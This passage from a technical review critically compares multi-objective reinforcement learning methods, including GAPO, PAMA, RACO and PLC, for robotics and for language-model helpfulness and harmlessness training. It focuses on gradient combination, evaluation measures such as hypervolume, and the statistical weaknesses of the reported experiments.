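| G1 humanoid on rough ground | 46.47 ± 1.18 | 48.10 ± 1.66 |
| Allegro hand turning a cube | 167.70 ± 6.94 | 174.81 ± 5.91 |
| Digit walking and handling | 23.45 ± 3.78 | 33.06 ± 11.36 |
| Go2 quadruped on rough ground | 36.84 ± 0.25 | 36.34 ± 0.65 |

GCR-PPO did better on the first four and worse on the last. Only the Humanoid result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests. But the gains grew with the number of conflicting gradient pairs (rank correlation 0.74), which is harder to dismiss as chance.

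GCR-PPO's returns were higher, but its spread between seeds was wider on 8 of the 13 tasks, and three times as wide on Digit. Munn and colleagues list seed variability as a limitation, even though they say the method improves stability. They also reran the runs, at most 2%, in which numerical problems produced abnormally low rewards. They did this for both methods, but a study of stability should count those failures.

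Much of the benefit on harder tasks came from giving some rewards priority. When a task reward conflicts with a penalty, such as one on motor torque, GCR-PPO changes only the penalty's gradient. Without this rule, it still improved returns on the standard tasks by 4.8%, but on the two custom task families its average result was 17% worse than PPO's. With the rule, it was 41% better. (These percentages divide the difference by the average of the two returns.) The PPO baseline used no equivalent information about priorities. A stronger comparison would also include PPO trained with larger weights on the task rewards and evaluated on the original total.

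### Conflict-averse control with constraints

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make a more direct case against weighted sums. Their algorithm, CoMOGA, turns each objective into a minimum required improvement. With $g_i$ as the gradient of return $i$, it solves

$$\min_d\ d^\top Hd\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle g_i,d\rangle\ge\omega_i e_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

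In this formula, $H$ measures the size of a policy change and is not the curvature matrix from the tangent equation. The number $e_i$ is the largest first-order gain that objective $i$ could make alone within a step of size $\epsilon$. Safety limits are added as further constraints. If the solution is longer than $\epsilon$, CoMOGA shortens it. If the policy already breaks a safety limit, the next update addresses only safety.

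For the earlier gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-3,1)$, with equal weights, $\epsilon=1$ and ordinary distance in place of $H$, the required gains are 0.5 and 1.58. The shortest step that meets them is $(0.5,\ 3.08)$. Shortening this step to length 1 gives $(0.16,\ 0.99)$, which raises the returns by 0.16 and 0.51.

Multiplying a sub-reward by 10 doesn't change this update, because both sides of its constraint grow tenfold. The weights therefore represent shares of each objective's best possible gain, and, as with MO-MPO's limits, weights fitted to human comparisons can't simply replace them.

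CoMOGA also has the stopping problem that Kurin and colleagues describe. When all the weights are positive and no direction improves every objective, the constraints have no solution, and the algorithm sets the objectives' update to zero. Kim and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a modified version converges to an undominated policy that meets the safety limits. The proof shows that this policy is optimal for the mixing weights the algorithm settles on, which may differ from the user's. It also assumes that shrinking step sizes make the policy converge, which isn't true in general.

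The CoMOGA experiments covered six tasks with safety constraints and six without, with five seeds each. The baselines included CAPQL and PD-MORL, which use weighted sums, LP3, which extends MO-MPO, and CAGrad. CoMOGA had the largest hypervolume on all six constrained tasks and on three of the unconstrained ones. Separating a few gradients added little training time. On one constrained task, CoMOGA took about 17.5 hours and CAPQL took 16.8.

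CoMOGA and the weighted-sum baselines were not compared under equal conditions. On the constrained tasks, CoMOGA used batches of 10,000 samples and CAPQL used 256, while CAPQL's replay buffer was ten times as large. Both used batches of 256 on the unconstrained tasks. The listed settings include no reward normalisation for any method, and Kim and colleagues report a sensitivity study only for CoMOGA. They also omitted PD-MORL's preference-alignment step from the main comparison. Restoring it improved PD-MORL's results on Ant and Hopper but worsened them on Humanoid and Walker2d.

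Their ablation is more informative. On a two-legged and a four-legged robot, they replaced CoMOGA's handling of the objectives with a weighted sum and kept its handling of safety constraints. Safety remained steady but hypervolume fell. This supports the method, but it doesn't show that conflict between objectives caused the drop, because the change also removed CoMOGA's insensitivity to reward scale. In Kim and colleagues' two-parameter illustration, the weighted sum gets stuck from one starting point because one gradient is much larger than the other. Normalising the sub-rewards before summing them would help separate the two explanations.

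The learning curves can also make the results look more certain than they are, because the shading covers only a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the mean. With five seeds, a 95% confidence interval would be about five times as wide.

### PreCo and COLA

*Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents PreCo, which trains one policy that takes the user's weights as an input. Its regulariser is meant to steer the policy to the part of the Pareto front that matches those weights. In environments with up to six objectives, Yang and colleagues report significantly better control than existing methods, along with more varied and useful solutions.

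*COLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) works on a different part of the algorithm. It gives all preferences a shared internal representation, so the system doesn't have to relearn common knowledge for each one. It also adds a regularisation term to the value function to stop conflicting preferences from distorting its estimates. Li, Tang and colleagues report that COLA clearly outperforms earlier methods on a range of continuous-control tasks.

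A better value function can make the policy gradient more stable even when gradients are combined in the same way, so COLA's results don't show that using a weighted sum of gradients is the problem. To show an advantage over a well-tuned weighted sum, either method would have to outperform one with normalised sub-rewards, the same value function and as much tuning.

### Why hypervolume can mislead

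Most of these comparisons use hypervolume, which measures how well a set of policies covers the Pareto front. But POPR produces one policy for one person's weights, and the set with the larger hypervolume may serve that person worse.

Suppose one method finds a single policy with returns (7, 7), and another finds three policies with returns (10, 3), (6, 6) and (3, 10). Their hypervolumes, measured from (0, 0), are 49 and 60, so the second method ranks higher. However, a person who weights the two objectives equally gets a weighted return of 7 from the first method and at most 6.5 from the second. Moving the reference point to (3, 3) also reverses the ranking, because the hypervolumes become 16 and 9.

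Choosing the reference point is also a practical problem. Kim and colleagues derive it from the pooled front of all the methods they compare, so adding another method can change every method's score.

Hypervolume also can't show whether a policy responds to the weights it receives. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested this on Tetris, Snake and a team battle game (MOBA). They compared ordinary PPO, which ignores the weights, with a version that takes them as an input. They trained 30 agents per method and game, selected the best, and tested the agent that takes weights under 30 weight vectors.

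| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary PPO | Hypervolume, responsive PPO | Rank correlation between weight and return, by objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

Ordinary PPO had the larger hypervolume on two of the three games, although users cannot steer it. The last column applies only to the responsive agent and shows whether giving an objective more weight tends to raise its return. In Tetris, it does for all three objectives. In Snake, giving more weight to the second objective, the corpse reward, tended to lower its return, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the reward was poorly designed.

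Expected utility has a related weakness. It scores each weight vector using the best policy in the method's set, even if the agent would behave differently when given those weights. In the example with three policies, an agent given equal weights might produce (6, 6), which has a utility of 6, but expected utility would use the 6.5 from (10, 3).

When one person receives a single policy, the natural measure is that policy's weighted return, though this depends on the fitted weights being right. A direct check is to show people clips from the competing policies and record which they prefer.

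### How to measure stability

Comparisons of spread across seeds should include every run, even those that crash. They also take more runs than comparisons of averages. If results are roughly normally distributed, one method's standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other's to differ significantly at the 5% level with five runs each, or about twice the other's with ten runs each. POPR's experiments used five runs per task, so they could only have detected a very large reduction in spread.

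A small spread can also be a bad sign. Munn and colleagues found that, on their custom tasks, the version of GCR-PPO without priorities varied less because its policies solved the main task but failed to meet the added objectives. Reports should therefore always give the spread alongside the average return.

**Drops in each sub-return.** A change of weights is supposed to lower some sub-returns, so a drop isn't necessarily a failure. A useful measure is how far a sub-return falls below both its starting level and its intended final level:

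$$E_i=\max\Big(0,\ \min\big(J_i^{\text{start}},\,J_i^{\text{target}}\big)-\min_t J_i(\theta_t)\Big).$$

Suppose new weights should move the door-opening arm from policy A, with returns of 9 for progress, 4 for smoothness and 3 for energy saving, to policy B, with returns of 6, 8 and 6. Progress has to fall from 9 to 6. If it dips to 2 on the way, the excess drop is 4. If energy saving dips from 3 to 1 before rising to 6, its excess drop is 2. If smoothness rises quickly enough, neither dip may be visible in the weighted total.

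The minimum over many noisy evaluations is biased downwards, so each method needs the same number of evaluations and the same number of test episodes per evaluation.

**Recovery after a weight change.** One measure is the number of interactions a policy needs to make 95% of the possible gain in weighted return. Another is the total shortfall along the way,

$$S=\sum_t\big(J_\omega^{\text{ref}}-J_\omega(\theta_t)\big),$$

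summed over equally spaced evaluations. The reference level $J_\omega^{\text{ref}}$ should be the best weighted return that any method reaches after long training. If each method were judged against its own final level, one that stopped early at a poor policy would appear to recover quickly.

A policy that takes weights as an input is a useful baseline because it may need no retraining when the weights change. In a Tetris demonstration, de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights halfway through a 1,000-step episode to favour rotating pieces instead of dropping them quickly and completing combos. The agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, after a short delay that they attribute to the network's memory. POPR would have to outperform such a policy to justify further training after each change, at least for weights within the range that policy was trained on.

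**Response in the right direction.** Suppose the weight on objective $i$ rises relative to the others, whose weights keep the same ratios. Let $K$ be the weighted sum of the other returns, and let $c$ be the relative weight on $J_i$. If one policy is optimal at $c$ and another, marked with a prime, is optimal at a larger $c'$, then

$$K+cJ_i\ge K'+cJ_i'\quad\text{and}\quad K'+c'J_i'\ge K+c'J_i.$$

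Adding these gives $(c'-c)(J_i'-J_i)\ge0$, so $J_i$ can't fall if both policies are exactly optimal. If it falls after training has settled, by more than evaluation noise explains, at least one of the two policies isn't optimal for its weights. This check doesn't require knowing the true Pareto front and applies equally to POPR and a plain weighted sum.

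## Several reward models in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Its objectives can conflict too, since a model that refuses every risky request is less harmful but also less helpful. Developers can collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to each set, and train the language model on both. Each objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a copy of the language model from before this stage of training:

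$$J_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of the objectives contains the penalty once.

### What separate gradients cost

Language models are so large that the methods from earlier sections need a lot of memory and computation. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) analyses these requirements for MGDA with $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters. Storing the gradients takes space proportional to $nd$, and computing their inner products takes time proportional to $n^2d$. At 7 billion parameters, one gradient in 16-bit numbers takes 14 gigabytes, on top of the model itself.

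They estimate that computing the inner products for ten objectives and 10 billion parameters takes about $10^{12}$ operations, and call this infeasible. But by a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so $10^{12}$ operations is only enough to train a model of that size on about 17 tokens. The memory required and the extra backward pass for each objective are greater burdens than the inner products.

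Low-rank adapters (LoRA) greatly reduce the memory needed, though the backward passes still take time. They freeze the original network and train small matrices added to it. Rank-64 adapters on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers, a common setup for a 7-billion-parameter model, have about 34 million trainable parameters, so each gradient takes under 70 megabytes.

### Rescaling the gradients

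MGDA gives every objective with a positive weight the same gain, so an objective that is already near its best level holds back the others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, address this with GAPO, which divides each gradient by a power of its length before solving the MGDA problem:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p},\qquad d=\sum_i\alpha_i\hat g_i.$$

Unless the policy is Pareto-stationary, a step along $d$ raises, to first order, every return. The gains are proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$ for objectives with positive $\alpha_i$. For the earlier gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-3,1)$, MGDA raises both returns by 0.059. GAPO raises them by 0.026 and 0.081 with $p=1$, and by 0.006 and 0.059 with $p=2$.

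With two objectives, GAPO reduces to simpler rules. At $p=1$, both rescaled gradients have length 1, so their shortest mixture is always the midpoint and the weights need no optimisation. At $p=2$, the update points in the same direction as PCGrad's if the gradients conflict.

The P-GAPO variant replaces $\alpha$ with the user's weights and always uses $p=1$, which removes the guarantee. For example, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the first return falls whenever the angle between the gradients exceeds about 104 degrees.

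GAPO's implementation departs from its theory. To save memory, Li, Zhang and colleagues use only the last layer's gradients, which can't guarantee a common ascent direction for the whole network. In their appendix, they also apply the weights $\alpha$ to the original losses instead of the rescaled ones. If the code does the same, GAPO with two objectives and $p=1$ is an equally weighted sum of two separately clipped PPO losses.

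Mistral-7B was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 entries with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The baselines included Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and Fast RL, which adjusts the reward weights during training. The table gives the test scores, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
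| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 |
| PPO, harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 6.50 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 |

Both versions of GAPO dominate MGDA, Fast RL and Safe RLHF. But the comparison leaves out the most obvious baseline, a fixed weighted sum, and doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

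A separate test compared P-GAPO with a weighted sum at four weight settings. P-GAPO mostly did better at the balanced settings (0.4 and 0.6 on helpfulness), and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The comparisons are not quite like-for-like, because normalising the gradients changes what a weight means.

### Giving every objective a veto

PAMA, the method of He and Maghsudi, needs only one backward pass. It computes an advantage for each objective, replaces negative advantages with zero, and solves the MGDA problem on these numbers instead of on the gradients:

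$$\min_{c}\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2\quad\text{with}\quad A_i\ge0,\ c_i\ge0,\ \sum_i c_i=1.$$

The method scores each token by its smallest advantage across the objectives, or as zero if that advantage is negative. Advantages of 3 and 1 give a score of 1, and advantages of 3 and −2 give 0. So a negative advantage on any objective stops the method from directly raising the token's probability. The method never directly lowers a bad token's probability, which falls only as other tokens become more likely.

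He and Maghsudi state that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point if the losses are smooth, the rewards are bounded and the steps are small. Their proof looks incomplete. It bounds a sum of squared gradients, each multiplied by a factor that depends on how far that objective's advantage exceeds the smallest one. This factor is zero for the objective with the smallest advantage, so the bound doesn't force the gradient to shrink.

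The veto can also stop training at a point that isn't Pareto-stationary. In the two-state example from Lu and colleagues, every action helps one objective and hurts the other, yet changing the policy in both states at once raises both returns. PAMA gives every action in that example a value of zero and makes no update.

The experiments used models of three sizes. GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, was trained to write long, positive film reviews. Over eight seeds, PAMA scored 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for a fixed weighted sum. On GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, PAMA raised both humour and length, while the weighted sum raised mainly length.

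The largest model, LLaMA-2 7B, was trained to give harmless and long answers. The test scores don't support He and Maghsudi's description of PAMA as strong on both objectives.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA, approximate version | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

PAMA gave the most harmless answers but also the shortest, so no method here dominates another. The GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 results each come from a single seed. Unlike PAMA, the MGDA baseline kept its negative advantages, so comparing the two methods can't separate the effect of the veto from the effect of discarding negative advantages. Running a weighted sum on the same truncated advantages as PAMA would separate these effects.

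### Working from comparisons directly

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, do without reward models. Their method, RACO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, DPO computes

$$z=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

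and minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with a scaled log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. Each objective has its own labels and its own loss $L_i$, and setting $g_i=-\nabla L_i$ keeps the notation used so far.

RACO applies CAGrad to these gradients, starting from the user's weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_i w_ig_i$. It then caps each gradient's weight $p_i$ in CAGrad's correction at the user's weight for that objective:

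$$\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i),\qquad d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i\tilde p_ig_i}{\|\sum_i\tilde p_ig_i\|}.$$

The cap is meant to stop the correction from favouring an objective the user cares little about, but it only partly succeeds. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad chooses correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The cap changes them to 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the length of the mixture then restores the size of the correction, so the second objective still has a 40% share, twice the user's weight.

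If the correction uses only one gradient, the cap has no effect. For example, with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-3,1)$, user weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and $c=0.5$, the weighted gradient is $(0.2,\ 0.2)$. A step along it lowers the second return by 0.4. CAGrad corrects it with the second gradient alone, so the update is about $(0.066,\ 0.245)$ with or without the cap. This update raises the first return by 0.066 and the second by 0.047.

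Chen and colleagues prove that for smooth losses, small steps and $c<1$, every limit point of RACO is a stationary point of the user's weighted loss $L_w=\sum_iw_iL_i$. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$,

$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla L_w(\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta(1-c^2)T}.$$

The bound is smallest at $c=0$, which is the plain weighted sum, so the theorem is no reason to prefer RACO. A further result shows that with two objectives the cap can improve the guaranteed one-step decrease in $L_w$, but only relative to CAGrad without the cap. Both proofs assume full gradients and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, don't cover training on small batches.

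One test of RACO was to write summaries of Reddit posts that were both good and short. People had labelled the better summary in each of 92,858 pairs, and the shorter summary was always labelled the more concise. The two labels disagreed in 60% of the pairs. The baselines were a weighted sum of DPO losses and AMoPO, another method without reward models. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO had the best Pareto front across five weight settings. With a quality weight of 0.8 on the Llama model, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

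The result is partly explained by the measure used on this task, which averages $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x))$ over held-out pairs for each objective. If the labels disagree on a pair, its two values sum to 1, so any gain on one objective is an equal loss on the other. Improving both averages therefore requires a better fit on pairs where the labels agree. RACO may do this because its correction can cancel much of the gradient from the disagreeing pairs. Giving the agreeing pairs more weight in an ordinary weighted loss might work as well, with a single backward pass.

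On BeaverTails, a set of safety-related prompts, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models with 4 billion parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO's answers beat the baselines' in 43% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, weights and baseline. Several of these win rates were below 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first, whereas RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness.

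### Accepting temporary losses

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, take the opposite view from PAMA. They argue that forbidding losses traps training in poor compromises, and that a model may need to get worse on one objective for a while to reach a better policy. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), discounts one objective's objection to a token when the others favour that token. For objective $k$, it computes the others' support $S_k$ and a multiplier $m_k$:

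$$S_k=\frac{\sum_{j\ne k}w_jA_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j\ne k}w_j^2}},\qquad m_k=\frac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}}\ \text{ if } A_k<0\le S_k,\ \text{ and } m_k=1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

PPO then uses the combined advantage $\sum_kw_km_kA_k$. The table shows how three methods would value the same tokens, with equal weights and $\tau=0.5$.

| Advantages of the token | Weighted sum | PAMA | PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
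| 3 and −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 and −3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| −1 and −2 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

In the third row, PLC is lenient enough to make the token more likely even though it is worse than average under the user's weights. With two objectives, $w_j$ cancels out of $S_k$, so the support doesn't depend on the weights. If the user puts 0.1 on the first objective and 0.9 on the second, the weighted sum gives this token −2.5, but PLC still gives it about +0.1. The "dominant coalition" that Tan and colleagues describe can therefore be one objective with a tenth of the weight.

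A weighted sum already accepts losses on one objective when the total rises, so extra leniency is useful only if optimisation is stuck at a poor local optimum of that sum. PLC's definition of a trap doesn't isolate that case. Tan and colleagues define a trap as a point where the weighted gradients cancel but the other objectives could still gain substantially at the expense of one. At such a point, the others can gain up to $w_k\|g_k\|$ per unit of movement, which is positive wherever objectives trade off, including at the best possible policy for the user's weights.

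The two-parameter example used for tangents shows this. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the point with the highest weighted return still leaves a possible gain of 0.44. To show that PLC can escape from traps, Tan and colleagues assume that the weighted return curves upwards in the direction favoured by the other objectives. This example does not meet that assumption, because the weighted return curves downwards in every direction at the optimum.

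The convergence theorem for PLC also assumes that advantages shrink to zero near the final policy. In a real trade-off, a token can keep a large positive advantage on one objective and a large negative one on another. PLC would then keep discounting the negative advantage, and training could settle on a policy that is not the user's optimum.

### Do the experiments favour leniency?

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons to test PLC against GAPO and several other methods. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers from 0 to 10. PLC averaged 7.49 over helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 7.03 for GAPO and 6.49 for Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired rewards into the prompt. PLC also beat GAPO on each objective separately, whether DeepSeek-V3.2 or the reward models did the scoring.

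However, GAPO used a quarter of PLC's learning rate, smaller batches and a clipping range half as wide. The reported spread is across test prompts rather than training runs, so it doesn't show whether a new run would give the same ranking.

The ablation is better evidence because it removes only the discount and leaves a weighted sum. Without the discount, rewards levelled off at lower values. This supports the discount, but not necessarily the idea of crossing a valley to reach a better policy, because the discount also makes many advantages larger and removes many negative ones. More direct evidence would be a run in which one reward fell and later rose above its old level while the weighted sum stayed the same.

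The results for different values of $\tau$ add to the doubt. The humour and helpfulness scores added up to 2.68 at $\tau=0.01$, 2.52 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. The lowest total came at 0.5, the value in the paper's list of training settings. At $\tau=5$ the discount is mild, so the method is close to a weighted sum, yet it still did slightly better than at 0.5. The uneven pattern could be noise between runs.

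PAMA and PLC differ in how they treat tokens that help one objective and hurt another, yet both papers report gains over a weighted sum. Both methods discard many negative advantages, which could explain some of the gains, so the results don't settle whether temporary losses help. GAPO doesn't settle this either, because it forbids losses in the overall returns but allows individual tokens to hurt an objective. A direct test would give all the methods the same critics, step sizes and number of samples, and include a weighted sum with truncated advantages.

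### Changing the weights or ranking the responses

Methods that act on rewards instead of gradients avoid the extra backward passes. In the GAPO experiments, Fast RL, which only adjusts the reward weights, averaged 6.50, close to MGDA's 6.64. On prompts from HH-RLHF, Fast RL did better than MGDA, with 10.45 against 9.56. GAPO outperformed both on each test set.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents ParetoPO, a method for training language models that use tools such as search engines. Its two objectives are correct answers and few tool calls, and a program can measure both without human comparisons. In its first stage, ParetoPO keeps the objectives' weights fixed and multiplies the weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2 that grows with recent improvements in hypervolume. This factor has no effect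 if it is the same for every response to a prompt, because the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of those responses' rewards.

In the second stage, ParetoPO ranks the responses to each prompt by dominance. Undominated responses get rank 1, responses that only rank-1 responses dominate get rank 2, and so on. With $N$ ranks, a response of rank $\rho$ gets the advantage

$$A=N-\rho+1+b\,(\hat r-0.5),\qquad b\le1,$$

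where $\hat r$ is its weighted reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its rank. The user's weights can therefore reorder responses within a rank but can't move a response above one with a better rank.

This can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one tool call was enough for a question earlier in training, and the current responses are a correct answer with two calls, a correct answer with three calls, and a wrong answer with one call. The correct answer with two calls dominates the one with three, but neither dominates the wrong answer. With $b=0.5$ and weights that favour accuracy, the advantages are 2.25, 1 and 1.75 respectively, so the wrong answer gets a larger advantage than the correct answer with three calls.

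Li, Qian and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency than their baselines on mathematical reasoning and on questions that require combining several facts. Those results show that ranking can work when a program checks the answers. Learned rewards are noisier, and a small error in one can determine whether a response counts as dominated.

### Setting minimum levels

Constrained optimisation lets users set a minimum level for an objective instead of a weight. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO), Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) maximise one primary objective and set minimum levels for the others:

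$$\max_\pi\ P(\pi)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_k(\pi)\ge b_k.$$

$P$ is the probability that, on the primary objective, a person prefers the policy's response to a comparison policy's, and $Q_k$ is the same probability for secondary objective $k$. A user could, for example, ask for the most helpful model whose answers people find safer than the comparison policy's at least 60% of the time, a requirement that is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.4.

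The solution still uses a weighted sum. It scales each response's probability in proportion to $\exp\big((p+\sum_k\lambda_kq_k)/\tau\big)$, where $p$ and $q_k$ are the response's own preference probabilities. The algorithm raises $\lambda_k$ when objective $k$ is below its minimum and lowers $\lambda_k$ when it is above. Because the estimates come from limited data, MOPO applies each minimum to a pessimistic estimate of $Q_k$. It then trains the language model to imitate responses from the dataset, giving more weight to those the solution makes more likely.

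Agnihotri and colleagues report that a model with 1.3 billion parameters earned higher rewards than the baselines and dominated them. The choice of minimum matters, however. In the GAPO experiments, Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already so close to the minimum that the algorithm soon reduced the weight on harmlessness. Safe RLHF with a stricter minimum would have been a fairer baseline.

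### Who judges the responses

The GAPO scores in the table come from the same two reward models used to train the policies, so a policy that learned to exploit an error in either model would score well for doing so.

The PLC results show that a policy's harmlessness ranking can depend heavily on the judge. GAPO ranked fifth of six policies by the harmlessness reward model but second by DeepSeek's harmlessness scores. The policy with the highest harmlessness reward received 1.12 against PLC's 0.18, but DeepSeek scored it lower than PLC, at 8.71 against 9.28.

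Scoring outputs with a separate language model is a better check than scoring them with the training reward, but the tests were small. GPT-4o judged GAPO's harmlessness on 83 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. RACO's win rates are all close to multiples of 1/166, which is consistent with 83 prompts and ties counted as half a win. If so, most of the win rates between 43% and 60% are compatible with no difference between the methods compared.

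These experiments also cover a narrow range of conditions. The trained models in the four main papers had at most 8 billion parameters. Most tests had two objectives, and length was one of them in all of PAMA's main experiments. Tan and colleagues also tested helpfulness, harmlessness and humour together, and report that PLC had the best overall score. With more objectives, a veto like PAMA's would block more tokens. If each objective independently favoured half of all tokens, two objectives would both favour a quarter of them, and five would all favour only about 3%.

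Li, Zhang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both note that the field has no standard way to test whether responses match a user's weights. People could compare responses to the same prompt from two models trained for the same weights, saying which is more helpful, which is safer and which they prefer overall. The answers on helpfulness and safety would show whether both objectives had really improved, and the overall preference would show whether the trade-off suited the people comparing them. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power would take about 780 independent comparisons, more than nine times as many as the 83 prompts in the test.
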